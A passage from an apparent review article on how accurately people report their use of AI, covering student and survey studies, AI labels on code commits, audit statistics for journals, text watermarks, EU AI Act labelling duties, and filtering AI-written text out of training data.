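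An AI detector provides some further evidence that students under-reported AI's part in the writing. Permission to use AI raised the share of essay text that the detector classified as AI-generated by 22 percentage points. The 17% of students who reported using AI for drafting could not account for the whole increase, even if AI had written every word of their essays. The rest presumably came from editing with AI or from AI drafting that students didn't report.

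The students had permission to use AI and knew the researchers had provided the account, so they had little to gain by lying. They also admitted to more rule-breaking on a later test than the supervisors noticed. Permission to use AI for the essay raised self-reported violations on the test by 9.6 percentage points and observed violations by 5.6. Students who admit to breaking rules are unlikely to hide permitted AI drafting out of fear, though some may have been embarrassed that AI wrote part of their essay.

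The survey in *Generative AI in Higher Education* also found little reported use of AI for writing, with only 25.2% of the AI users saying they used it to write essays. The paper compared the survey's results with logs of other people's Claude and ChatGPT conversations and found broadly similar patterns. This is a weak test of accuracy, because in the Middlebury experiment students under-reported drafting by two-fifths even though explaining concepts was the most common purpose in both the reports and the chats.

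### Declarations, surveys and questionnaires without chat logs

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the AI declarations students submit with their coursework and their chat histories. *Structuring Transparency* (2026) describes a study at King's Business School in London in which 74% of students did not complete a compulsory AI declaration on the coversheet. In interviews, students blamed fear of academic consequences, unclear guidelines, uneven enforcement and the influence of their peers. Some considered the declaration an admission of plagiarism. Without records of who had used AI, we can't calculate a reporting rate, because some students who left the declaration blank may have had no AI use to report.

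*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) contrasts students' survey responses with logs of their work. Surveys of high-school students had found little or no change in self-reported cheating since ChatGPT came out. Rismanchian and colleagues examined 3.2 million records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform, to see whether students now worked faster on problems a chatbot could solve.

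One study compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require them to read and manipulate a graph. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time high-school students spent on word problems fell by 31% relative to graph problems. It fell by 27% among college students and hardly changed among ten-year-olds. On college placement tests, students also became faster at word problems, but only when nobody was supervising them.

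This is good evidence that students were using AI on the platform, but it doesn't show that they lied in surveys. The logs record time, not chats, and the survey questions were about dishonest behaviour. A student who thinks it is acceptable to use a chatbot for practice problems could honestly report no cheating.

Researchers can test a questionnaire thoroughly without checking the answers against people's behaviour. In *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing*, Hossain and Nawmi (2026) developed 20 statements about using AI for writing, such as "I rarely question the accuracy or reliability of suggestions", and gave them to 382 undergraduates. They compared the responses with the same students' answers to other questions, such as how much they knew about AI. This comparison can't detect a student who plays down AI use in every answer, because that student's answers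 would appear consistent.

Hossain and Nawmi also interviewed 14 of the students. Seven said they had handed over much of their work to AI in the past, but none said they still did. The students may have changed their habits, or they may find past reliance easier to admit than current reliance. Hossain and Nawmi acknowledge that they had no chat logs and that students may have under-reported current heavy reliance.

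Students who describe themselves as careful AI users may not behave carefully. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), students' ratings of their own AI skills and self-awareness did not predict how well they managed their use of a chatbot in a science task.

### Asking for advice or asking for a decision

People can also misjudge what kind of help they usually ask for. For *LLMs as Oracles*, a study of personal questions such as whether to quit a job, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) analysed 140,834 messages from the ChatGPT and Claude histories of 52 people. Before uploading their histories, participants ranked eight roles by how often they had used AI in each. In four roles, the AI supplies a judgment, a decision or a finished personal message, while in the other four it helps people form their own, for example by listing options or editing a draft. A language model then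 sorted each person's messages into the same roles.

Only 12 of the 52 participants correctly named their most frequent role. Picking one of the eight roles at random would have given six or seven correct answers. Most errors made people look more independent than they were. Asking the AI to make a decision came third in the participants' reports but first in their messages. Asking it to explain different perspectives came second in the reports but second to last in the messages. One participant wrote, "I knew I used it a lot, but not 66% of the time!"

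Some of the mismatch may come from the language model's sorting, which agreed with each of two human annotators on just under three-quarters of a test sample. People may also remember both "What should I do?" and "What could I do?" as asking for advice, since the difference is small. After seeing the analysis, 92% of participants agreed that it accurately reflected their AI use, though people may accept a plausible description of themselves without being able to check it.

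Describing a habit is harder than disclosing AI use in a finished work. The participants had to summarise months of conversations, most of which left nothing to look back at, whereas an author has one work to describe and can often reopen the chats. However, authors have more to lose by admitting that the AI made the decisions. The study is therefore better evidence about surveys of general use than about disclosures. It still suggests that authors asked to separate advice from decisions on a form may describe some of the AI's decisions as advice without realising it.

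### Labels on computer code

Programmers save their work in *commits*, which are sets of changes with a short message attached, and propose them to a shared project in *pull requests*. They can state in either one that AI helped. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) describes some projects that ask contributors to name the tool and say how much it helped. One makes them choose between "fully AI-generated", "mostly AI-generated" and "mostly human-written". According to the paper, it is unclear whether contributors follow such requests.

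*Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) counted disclosures in 19 scientific software projects. The median quantum computing project disclosed AI use in 0.43% of its 2026 pull requests, compared with 4.56% for the median project in other sciences. All eight of the other projects ask for disclosure, but only three of the 11 quantum projects do. One person can also account for most of a project's disclosures. In one project, half of the year's commits (1,145) carried a disclosure, and one maintainer wrote 1,107 of them. Without a record of actual AI use, we can't tell what share of it contributors disclosed.

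Software adds many AI labels automatically, so they are not self-reports. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) explains that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, names Claude as a co-author on every commit it produces. The researchers found 7.8 million such commits in 13 months. Programmers can delete the label, and code copied from a chatbot and committed by hand doesn't automatically get one. The number of labels may therefore rise because programmers switch from chatbots to agents, even if they don't use AI more or become more open about it.

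*Visible Adoption, Untracked Contribution* (2026) examined 23,065 commits by students in three years of a design course and found none with an AI co-author label. Yet some students had named AI tools in the text files that introduced their projects. Checking only the commits would have missed these disclosures.

Settings files are closer to an independent check, because they suggest that someone prepared a project for an AI tool. *A Dataset of Agentic AI Coding Tool Configurations* (2026) examined 4,738 projects with such files and found AI-labelled commits in 3,392 of them (72%). In the other 1,346 projects, people may have set up the tool without using it, or used it without labelling their commits. The 72% figure is also weak evidence of how completely people disclose AI use, because a project counted even if only one commit among thousands was labelled.

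Programmers are often as vague as scientific authors about what AI contributed. *The AI Attribution Paradox* (2025) found that most developers in its data acknowledged AI tools in some way, but very few said AI had written any of the code.

No published study seems to have checked programmers' statements or commit labels against the coding tools' own records. Google uses such records to calculate how much of its code comes from AI. An employer could ask programmers to estimate the AI's share of each commit and compare their answers with the tool's count. If the estimates and the count followed the same counting rule, this would be a more exact test than any of the studies of writing has provided.

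### What logs leave out

Missing records can lead researchers to misjudge whether a report is accurate. Suppose a student used ChatGPT for ten assignments and Gemini for another ten, but reports using AI for only ten. A researcher with only the ChatGPT history would consider the report correct. If the student truthfully reported all twenty, the researcher might think the student had exaggerated. The risk is considerable in the Prolific study because about three-quarters of the donors also used other AI services.

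The people who share their histories may also differ from those who don't. Sehgal and colleagues began with 2,884 eligible workers, of whom 767 donated their ChatGPT histories for an unrelated study and 425 later added their Prolific records. Those 425 had used ChatGPT about as often as the 342 who stopped after the first donation, with medians of 0.25 and 0.26 conversations a day. This suggests that the second step did not favor heavier or lighter users, but it doesn't show whether the 2,117 people who never donated a history were different. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, 52 of the 139 people who qualified completed the donation. People with something to hide are probably less likely to donate, so such studies may underestimate concealment.

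Knowing that researchers will see the record can also make people more honest. The Middlebury students used an account the researchers provided, and the participants in the study of personal questions knew they would upload their chats. Authors who fill in a journal's form rarely expect anyone to ask for their chats, so their reports may be less accurate.

A chat history records what the AI offered, but not what the person did with it. In the opening example, the chat history would include all five points and the 300 words pasted into the 1,000-word report, but it would not show that the writer later rewrote half of those words. A version history of the document would show the pasting and rewriting, but not where the points came from. A researcher would need both records to check the statement "The chatbot supplied all five points, and about 150 of its words remain."

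Records of the writing process have another weakness when they contain only the timing and size of changes. *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?* (2026) found that such records clearly identify work handed over completely to AI, even if the software saves the document only every 45 seconds. But they barely distinguish ordinary collaboration with AI from work done with minimal help. The method classified at most 0.5% of real work as completely handed over, so it would rarely lead to false accusations. It could help refute a student who pasted in a whole essay and claims to have written it alone, but it could not show whether AI contributed a tenth of the essay or half.

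## Relying on disclosures to decide what needs checking

An editor who learns that an AI agent ran a paper's statistics may send the paper to a statistician. A software company may require a second reviewer for code that AI wrote. Both are examples of *provenance-based oversight*, which means using how a work was made to decide how closely to check it or who is responsible for it. The alternative is to judge every work only by its contents.

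Disclosures have three advantages as a basis for deciding what needs checking, but the errors people make when they report AI use weaken each one. Disclosures are very easy to collect, they can mention ideas that came from AI, which detectors miss, and they commit a named person to an account of the work.

### What a disclosure tells a checker

A journal can easily add a question about AI use to its submission form, but the answer is useful only if it helps someone decide what to check. An editor who reads only that the authors used AI for "language editing" has no particular passage or analysis to look at. *AI Disclosure Without Accountability* (2026) examined 80 recent articles from journals with AI policies and found disclosures in 14. Eight were vague acknowledgements, five described the AI use in more detail, and only one documented it well enough for readers to trace part of what the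 AI did. The study deliberately picked articles whose topic, method or style suggested AI use, so its counts are weak evidence about journals in general.

A disclosure may be the only public sign that an AI suggested a paper's hypothesis. An editor can reasonably rely on an honest "yes" to a question about using a chatbot for ideas. But authors often forget which ideas came from the chatbot, so the editor should not assume an idea is the author's own just because the disclosure doesn't list it.

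A signed statement gives the editor a specific claim to test and a person to ask about it. It adds little to the author's responsibility, because journals already hold authors responsible for everything in the paper. A disclosure box left blank adds nothing, because the author has claimed nothing. A false or missing statement may be an honest mistake.

Supporters of using disclosures this way must also assume, though they seldom say so, that works with a disclosure need closer checking than works without one.

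### When disclosing invites scrutiny

Disclosures look like an efficient guide to which works to check. Suppose a journal receives 1,000 works. AI helped with 280 of them, and 100 of those disclose it. The editor has time to check 100 closely. If the editor picks the 100 with a disclosure, all of them will be AI-assisted. If the editor picks 100 of the other 900 at random, only about 20 will be.

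But the editor wants to find errors, not AI use. Suppose authors who disclose AI use tend to be more careful, so that 2% of their works contain an invented reference, compared with 15% of works with undisclosed AI use. Checking 100 disclosed works would find two invented references. Checking 100 works without a disclosure, 20 of them AI-assisted, would find three, plus any errors in the 80 that people wrote alone. At that 20% share, works without a disclosure are the better target whenever undisclosed AI-assisted works are more than five times as error-prone as disclosed ones. Checking only disclosed works won't show whether this is true.

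Extra checks also give authors another reason not to disclose AI use, besides the loss of trust that disclosure can bring. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia (2026) warn in *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* that people will declare less AI use if they suspect that declaring it invites scrutiny. If half of the 100 authors stopped disclosing the following year, the reporting rate would fall from 36% to 18%. Seeing fewer disclosures, the editor might conclude that AI use was falling. The 50 authors who still disclosed would face all the extra checks.

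A journal can avoid much of this by choosing what to check without looking at the disclosures. It could closely check every paper that recommends a drug dose, for example, and a random selection of the rest. The checker would then use the disclosure to decide what to look for. If the authors disclosed AI-written code, the checker would focus on the code instead of the references. Authors would have less to fear from such a system, provided the journal explained it on the form.

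### Auditing the works that disclose nothing

Random checks can also help the journal estimate how many authors leave out AI use. Suppose the journal knows that 100 of its 1,000 works disclose help from AI, but not that 280 had it. It asks a random 100 of the other 900 authors for their chat and version histories, and 20 of these logs show AI use that the rule covers. If the same 20% applies to all 900, about 180 works have undisclosed AI use. Adding the 100 disclosed cases gives a total of 280, so the estimated reporting rate is 100 out of 280, or 36%.

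A different random 100 could have given a different result, so the true share of the 900 could plausibly be from 13% to 28%. That would mean roughly 120 to 250 undisclosed cases and a reporting rate between 29% and 45%. The journal would need about 300 logs to halve the margin of error.

Refusals can add more uncertainty than chance does. Suppose 30 of the 100 authors refuse or have deleted their logs, and 14 of the other 70 logs show AI use. That share is still 20%, so the estimate stays the same if the 30 missing authors used AI as often as the rest. If none of them used AI, the reporting rate is 44%, and if all of them did, it is 20%. An audit report should therefore give the number of refusals and the reporting rate at both extremes. Journals could reduce refusals by asking authors to agree to a possible audit when they submit, although authors who want to hide their AI use might then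 submit elsewhere.

Logs also miss some AI use. If they show only four in five cases, the sample really contains 25 cases rather than the 20 found, and the reporting rate falls to 31%. The calculation also assumes that all 100 disclosures are true. The journal could test this by requesting logs from some authors who disclosed AI use, which would also show how often they understate it.

An audit on this scale may not deter many people from hiding AI use, because each author who discloses none has a one-in-nine chance of being selected. Even if the logs always revealed hidden use, an author who cared only about reputation would benefit from disclosing only if exposure damaged it more than nine times as much as disclosure. The journal can raise the chance of selection, raise the penalty for a false denial, or make disclosure less damaging.

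### Records made during the work

Authors can report AI use more accurately if they have a record of it, and auditors need such records to check them. The available kinds differ in what they can prove:

| Record | What it can prove | What it misses | What defeats it | Cost in privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version history | When each passage appeared, and whether it arrived in one block | Where the words and ideas came from | Retyping AI text by hand | Exposes abandoned drafts and working hours |
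| Prompt log | What the person asked and what the AI replied | What the person used, and help from other services | A second account or a deleted chat | Can expose private or confidential questions |
| Writing tool that marks AI text | Which words came from the tool's own AI | Help from outside the tool | Retyping from another screen | Can expose the whole writing process |
| Label on a code commit | That a coding agent probably took part | Code copied from a chatbot, and how much the AI did | Deleting the label | Low, though it makes AI use public |
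| Text watermark | That one company's model probably chose many of the words | Ideas, light edits and other companies' models | Rewording, but not copying or retyping | Low if the mark doesn't identify the user |
| Signed metadata | That a certain tool made or processed a file | Anything taken out of the file | A screenshot, or copying the content to a new file | Depends on what the tool records |

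Paste records can expose AI use that people conceal. Welzel and Vincent told their 54 participants not to use outside AI tools, but excluded seven after examining what people had pasted and how quickly they had finished. The researchers had to infer that the pasted text came from a chatbot, since a paste record doesn't show the text's source.

Some writing tools record how a text was produced. HaLLMark, an experimental editor that Hoque and colleagues presented in 2024, stores a writer's prompts and highlights the text that came from its built-in AI. Grammarly Authorship, a commercial tool, sorts text by whether the writer typed it, pasted it or generated it with AI. A writer who has forgotten where a paragraph came from can look it up before filling in a disclosure form. These tools are less useful when a writer wants to hide AI use, because a writer can read a chatbot's answer on a phone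 and type it in, and the tool will count the words as the writer's own.

A text watermark is a pattern in the words themselves, so it doesn't depend on the writer's software. A language model produces one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time and often has several equally good options, such as "quick" and "fast". Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that the company's new models will choose between them using a secret key and the few preceding words, instead of an ordinary random number. Readers won't notice a difference, but anyone with the key can calculate how likely it is that Claude, Anthropic's model, helped write the text.

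Editing can quickly weaken a text watermark. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that OpenAI's detector, when set to mistakenly flag 1% of unwatermarked text, caught about 80% of watermarked 200-token passages, but only 17% after a quarter of the words were changed.

A simplified model shows how this can happen. Suppose the key gives each token a score between 0 and 1, and the scores average 0.5 in ordinary text and 0.565 in watermarked text. For 200-token passages, a detector that flags any average above 0.548 wrongly flags 1% of ordinary passages and catches about 80% of watermarked ones. Averages vary more in 50-token passages, so the threshold must rise to 0.595 to keep wrong flags at 1%, and the detector catches only 23% of watermarked passages.

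If each score depends on the token and the two before it, changing one token affects three scores. When someone changes a quarter of the tokens at random, only 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or 42%, of the scores are unaffected. The average score in a 200-token passage drops to 0.527, and the detector catches about 16% of such passages.

Even an intact watermark reveals little about who did the thinking. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited. A translation carries the full mark because Claude chooses every word, so if a researcher writes a paper alone in Portuguese and has Claude translate it, the English version will look AI-written. A paper based on a hypothesis from Claude will carry no mark if the researcher writes it up by hand.

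Checking for watermarks is also awkward when many companies use them. Hof (2026), in *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, imagines a hundred companies that run the same free model, each with its own key. A reader would have to ask all hundred whether a text was theirs. If each company's detector wrongly flagged 1% of human texts, and the errors were independent, 63% of human texts would trigger at least one detector.

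Signed metadata, a small note attached to a file, is easier to check because any compatible program can read it, but also easier to lose because a screenshot doesn't preserve it. Anthropic adds this metadata to image files that Claude makes or processes, following C2PA, an open standard that camera makers also use. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes using both signed metadata and watermarks, with a public tool for checking images and audio.

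### Matching the evidence to the rule

Even a perfect record of AI use doesn't show whether someone broke a rule. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia describe two conference reviewers. One writes a full review and has a chatbot correct the English, which most conferences allow. The other pastes a confidential manuscript into a public chatbot, which most forbid, but writes the whole review alone. A detector would be more likely to flag the first review.

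Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia propose that a checker start from the rule that applies to the person's role and task, then compare two explanations of the evidence, one in which the person followed the rule and one in which they broke it. The checker would then report the probability of a violation, the evidence used and missing, and the conditions under which the method is reliable. Unlike a bare score of 0.87, this report would give an accused author specific claims to dispute.

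They also want each conference to decide in advance how many false accusations it will accept. In their example, a conference receives 20,000 submissions and 1% of the authors break a rule. A detector that flags 80% of violators and 1% of everyone else would flag 160 violators and 198 authors who complied.

With these numbers, a flagged author has a 45% chance of being a violator. If the conference also finds an independent sign that is ten times as common among violators, the chance rises to 89%. A disclosure can also lower the chance. If the rule allows AI editing and the author declared it, we would expect a flag even from an honest author, so the flag is hardly evidence of a violation.

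This is a better use of disclosures than treating each one as a reason for suspicion. A disclosure that names the task, the tool, the stage of the work and the person who checked the output gives a checker something to compare with the text and the logs. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia distinguish four levels of evidence:

1. The text alone.
2. The text and a structured disclosure.
3. The text, provenance records and logs from approved tools.
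4. A nearly complete record of the work.

They expect the uncertainty to shrink at each level, but they haven't tested by how much. They propose to produce reviews by known methods, some allowed and some not, and measure how well checkers tell the two kinds apart at each level. Some of the reviewers would deliberately try to avoid detection. Cases that the rule doesn't settle, such as a chatbot expanding a reviewer's notes into a full review, would form a separate category.

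Collecting more evidence usually reduces privacy. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia oppose logging reviewers' keystrokes and prefer that reviewers use an approved AI tool that keeps its own log. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, already limits its reviewers to an approved model, which they may use only on certain papers. The conference can see what reviewers did with that model without monitoring their computers, but it can't see their use of other tools, which it would have to infer from the text. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia would never let a detector's report alone justify the most severe penalties.

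### What European law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required some AI content to carry marks or labels. It gives separate duties to *providers*, the companies that supply AI systems, and *deployers*, the organisations and people who use them professionally. Providers must mark AI-generated content in a form that software can detect. Under an amending law, they had until 2 December 2026 to do this for systems already on the market.

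According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), deployers must visibly label *deep fakes*, which are AI-made images, audio or video that could pass as authentic. They must also label AI-generated or AI-altered text that they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest, such as politics, health or science. A hidden watermark isn't enough, because readers must be able to notice the label without special tools. Large companies can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

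Text needs no label if someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it and either a person has reviewed it or an editor has controlled its content. The European Commission interprets this exemption as requiring a review that covers the substance and includes fact-checking, so a spelling check is not enough. The exemption no longer applies if an AI substantially changes the text after the editor approves it. A newspaper can publish an AI-written summary without a label if its editor has properly checked it. Someone who self-publishes an AI-written book about climate change without such a review must label it.

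The exemption is provenance-based oversight in the second sense, because a responsible person can take the place of a disclosure. This makes sense if the law is meant to make sure somebody has checked what the public reads. But a reader who sees no label can't tell whether people wrote the text or an editor approved what a chatbot wrote, so the labels are not a reliable way to estimate how much published text comes from AI. The duty to disclose also doesn't apply to private correspondence or reports that stay inside an organisation. Scientific articles can concern matters of public interest, but peer review and a responsible editor would normally exempt them.

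The marks and the labels therefore cover different texts. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, points out that the watermark can flag text that Claude only proofread, which the law doesn't require, and that a newspaper can publish a fully AI-written article without a label. Anthropic responded the next day that proofreading may leave too few of Claude's words to detect. Source code may carry neither a mark nor a label. The law firm William Fry reads the guidelines as excluding code from the marking duty, though separate documentation would still count as text.

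The public also can't easily check the marks. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) calls text watermarking an early technology with "significant limitations" and says OpenAI is offering detection to researchers first. *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* (Byrne, 2026) reported on the day the four-month transition ended that AI companies were still struggling to let people check whether a text came from their tools. Scott Aaronson, who worked on watermarking at OpenAI, told Byrne he was "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools.

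### How AI companies measure their own use

AI companies also publish figures on how much of their work AI does, and outsiders may use these to decide how closely to supervise the companies. Some figures come from logs and others from staff estimates. Google's character counts for code completion come from logs. Its more recent figure for all new code presumably does too, though Google may have changed how it counts.

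In a 2025 Anthropic survey of its own staff, 132 engineers and researchers estimated that they used Claude in about 60% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier. These figures measure how much of their work involved Claude, not how much of it Claude did. Respondents gave both figures in the same survey, so the reported growth depends on how well they remembered their habits from a year before.

Suppose a regulator required extra safety checks once AI did half of a company's research. Staff estimates could put a company above that threshold while its logs put it below, or the reverse, without anyone lying. The regulator would have to specify how to measure AI's share and audit the records behind the figure. It should also expect companies' reports to be biased in different ways from students' reports. A company that sells AI coding tools benefits from reporting a high share, but it would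 have a reason to report a low one if a high share brought more supervision.

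## Using disclosures to sort human from AI text in training data

Someone building a dataset of human text can use disclosures as free labels, keeping works with no AI disclosure and dropping the rest. How much this helps depends on why they want human text. A company training a language model may want to avoid training it mainly on the output of earlier models. A company that pays people to choose the better of two chatbot answers needs the choices to be human, because it could get a chatbot's choices for far less money. A linguist needs human text to study how people write.

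### Training models on the output of models

The best-known warning about training on AI-generated text is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, used it to generate an artificial dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the cycle. Later models produced more of the text that the first model was most likely to produce, along with errors that the first model would never have made. The researchers call this *model collapse*.

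Rare material disappears first because, unlike common material, it can easily be missing from a model's output by chance. Suppose a dialect word occurs in one of every 10,000 documents, and each model generates 10,000 documents to train the next. Even if a model reproduces every frequency perfectly, there is a 37% chance that none of its documents contains the word, and then no later model can learn it.

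This happens because each new dataset replaces the last. When Shumailov and colleagues instead kept a random 10% of the original articles in every round, performance got only slightly worse. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested keeping all the earlier data, using series of small language models trained on simple children's stories. Later models became worse at predicting the original stories when each model's output replaced the earlier data, but did as well as the first model or better when the output was added to it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so the experiment shows the value of keeping the original data, whoever wrote it.

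A simplified mathematical version, in which each model fits a straight-line relationship to the previous model's output, shows why. If each round replaces the data, every round adds the same amount of error, so after ten rounds the error is ten times that of the first model. If the data accumulate, the new data in round *i* make up only 1/*i* of the total and add only 1/*i*² as much error. The total error therefore never exceeds 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, or about 1.64, times the first model's error. Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, stress that this works even if nobody can tell real data from artificial. A company that keeps its old human text therefore doesn't need labels to avoid this kind of collapse.

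Other results are less reassuring. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues that as little as 0.1% AI text can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because a model's error can stay below a limit and still stop falling. In *Position* (2025), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues counted eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers, which explains some of the disagreement. They argue that the catastrophic forecasts rely on unrealistic assumptions, especially that companies delete all their earlier data, but they take the loss of rare material seriously. Schaeffer also worked on the experiment with the stories, so the two sources are not independent.

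Some AI text helps. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models on different mixtures. With large datasets, a model trained on one-third AI-rephrased web pages and two-thirds ordinary ones needed 5 to 10 times less training to predict text equally well. AI-written textbooks were riskier, since a dataset with one-third textbooks eventually beat web pages alone but one with two-thirds did worse. The study covers only a single round of training on AI text. In a smaller experiment, *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) found that low-quality AI text harmed a model even after later training on real text, while high-quality AI text improved it.

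A company training a general-purpose model therefore seems to need good texts, and a dataset that still contains enough rare material, more than it needs to know whether AI helped with each text. Authorship matters more to people who need human judgments or human prose.

### How much AI text a filter leaves behind

Suppose AI assisted a share *p* of the works in a collection. Authors disclose the AI use in a share *d* of those works (the reporting rate), and a share *f* of the unaided works carry a false disclosure. If we remove every work with a disclosure, the AI-assisted share of what remains is

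*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

After a filter removes works with an AI disclosure, the AI-assisted share of the remaining works is the number of AI-assisted works without a disclosure divided by the number of all works without one. If 300 of 1,000 works are AI-assisted, the reporting rate is 25%, and there are no false disclosures, the filter removes 75 works and leaves 925, of which 225 are AI-assisted. The AI-assisted share falls only from 30% to 24%.

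| Reporting rate (*d*) | False disclosures (*f*) | Works discarded per 1,000 | Unaided works among them | AI-assisted share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0% | 75 | 0 | 24.3% |
| 25% | 5% | 110 | 35 | 25.3% |
| 25% | 25% | 250 | 175 | 30.0% |
| 80% | 0% | 240 | 0 | 7.9% |
| 80% | 5% | 275 | 35 | 8.3% |

The filter lowers the AI-assisted share only if *d* is greater than *f*. When they are equal, as in the third row, it discards a quarter of the collection without changing the share. Even with no false disclosures, halving the AI-assisted share to 15% would require a reporting rate of 59%, and lowering it to 5% would require 88%.

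Published papers probably fall far short of that. If one paper disclosed AI use for every 40 that showed signs of it, as He and Bu report, the filter would leave 29.5%. At a higher ratio of one in five, it would leave 25.5%. *Conducting Eating Disorder Research in the Era of Generative AI* describes a survey in which 35 of 110 researchers who used generative AI (31.8%) said they had disclosed it. The share of their works with a disclosure may be lower, since some may not have disclosed AI use every time. Of the 75 who had not disclosed it, 60% said their use was too minor to mention. If they are right, the works that the filter misses contain less AI text than the ones it removes.

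A careless filter also discards work made without AI, even when its authors made no false disclosure. In 11% of the 150 AI statements that researchers read for *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the authors said they had used no AI. A program that looks only for the heading of an AI statement would discard those papers. A program that searches for the names of AI tools would discard research about AI. Cokyasar found that the share of engineering articles mentioning a language model, mostly as a subject of study, rose from 0.2% to 3.7%.

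Whether the filter is worthwhile depends on how much its user values each kind of work. In the second row of the table, it removes 75 AI-assisted works and 35 unaided ones, so it is worthwhile only if the harm from losing an unaided work is less than about twice the benefit of removing an AI-assisted one. With a reporting rate of 80%, that limit would rise to almost seven times the benefit. For general training, removing a well-written AI-assisted paper may have no benefit. A linguist studying human prose would benefit more from removing it, but a collection that is still a quarter AI-assisted would be a poor basis for that research.

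Disclosures work better for finding AI-assisted writing than for finding human writing. In the second row, 75 of the 110 works with a disclosure (68%) had help from AI, more than twice the share in the whole collection. Researchers who need real examples of AI-assisted papers, for instance to test a detector, could start with works that have a disclosure.

### Whose writing the filter removes

The formula treats all authors alike, but disclosure rates differ greatly between fields and publishers. Mohapatra and Pruthi found disclosures in 64% of ICLR 2026 submissions, while Cokyasar found them in 3.7% of engineering articles from 2025. If a collection contained equal numbers of these two kinds of work, removing every work with a disclosure would cut the machine-learning share from 50% to 27%. The remaining engineering articles could still contain a lot of AI text, because few of their authors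 were asked for a separate declaration.

A filter that removes articles with AI-use statements would remove mostly work from countries where English is not the main native language. In *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals*, 42 of the 51 articles with a statement came from such countries. The study doesn't give these countries' share of all articles, so we can't tell whether their authors disclose AI use more often. The filter would also remove some articles needlessly, because 12 of the 51 statements mention software that transcribed interviews, and in four the authors say they used no AI.

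Fourie compared economists' papers that disclose AI use with other papers by the same economists. The papers with a disclosure were longer and thanked 0.55 more research assistants by name, a difference equal to two-thirds of the average. Filtering out papers with a disclosure would therefore tend to remove economists' larger projects and keep their smaller ones.

More honest disclosure would leave less AI text in the collection, but filtering would still skew the collection because AI use is uneven. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that in August 2026 AI had generated or edited text on 32.8% of English-only web pages and 17.0% of pages with no English. A perfect filter would reduce English-only pages from 36% to about 32% of the pages they studied. They estimate that AI had generated or edited text on 29.5% of .com pages and about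 6% of American government and university pages, so the filter would also shift a dataset from business and personal sites toward government and university sites.

*Data Caricatures* (2025) notes that the list of blocked words used to clean C4, a large collection of web text, disproportionately removed African American Language. A filter based on AI disclosures could similarly remove a disproportionate share of the work of researchers who use AI to write in their second language.

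### Works that are partly AI

A yes-or-no label doesn't distinguish a paper with one AI-edited paragraph from one that a chatbot drafted. Aldawsari (2026), in *Disclosure in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, criticises journals that use such labels and proposes different disclosure requirements for low-risk and high-risk uses. His concern is research integrity, but the labels cause the same problem for people sorting human from AI text in training data.

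Suppose a training set includes 30 papers of 5,000 words each, and AI wrote a fifth of that text. Removing the papers would discard 150,000 words, of which people wrote 120,000. If the AI passages were labeled, we could discard only the 30,000 words that AI wrote. *LLMTrace* (2025), a dataset in English and Russian for training detectors, labels texts as human, AI or mixed and marks where the AI passages begin and end.

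*LLMTrace* could mark the AI passages because it produced them itself. Authors who label their own work from memory would make many mistakes, as participants did in Zindulka and colleagues' experiment, so the labels would have to come from records that the writing software keeps. Cutting out passages can also leave a text that makes no sense. A company training a model could avoid this by leaving the AI passages in place but training the model to predict only the human ones.

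Labels by task are easier to get, since authors remember what they used AI for better than which sentences it wrote. These labels would let people choose papers to suit their needs. If AI transcribed the interviews, everyone can keep the paper's prose. If AI translated the whole paper, someone collecting scientific findings might keep it, but a linguist studying English style should not. "Language editing" would still be a difficult label, because it leaves unclear how much of the text the AI changed.

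### Annotators and survey respondents

*Annotators* are people paid to label or compare examples, such as two answers from a chatbot. If they ask another chatbot which answer is better, the company unknowingly trains its model on that chatbot's preferences instead of human ones. Survey researchers have the same problem. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) distinguishes participants who have AI complete a whole study from those who use it only for parts, such as translation or wording. Researchers may mistake the second group's answers for purely human ones.

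Asking people whether they used AI and dropping those who say yes helps little. We can estimate the effect from Xu and Malkin's survey by assuming that everyone they flagged for pasting had used AI. On MTurk, removing everyone who said yes would lower the share of AI users only from 80% (39 of 49 people) to 73% (22 of 30). On Prolific, nobody said yes, so the filter would remove nobody.

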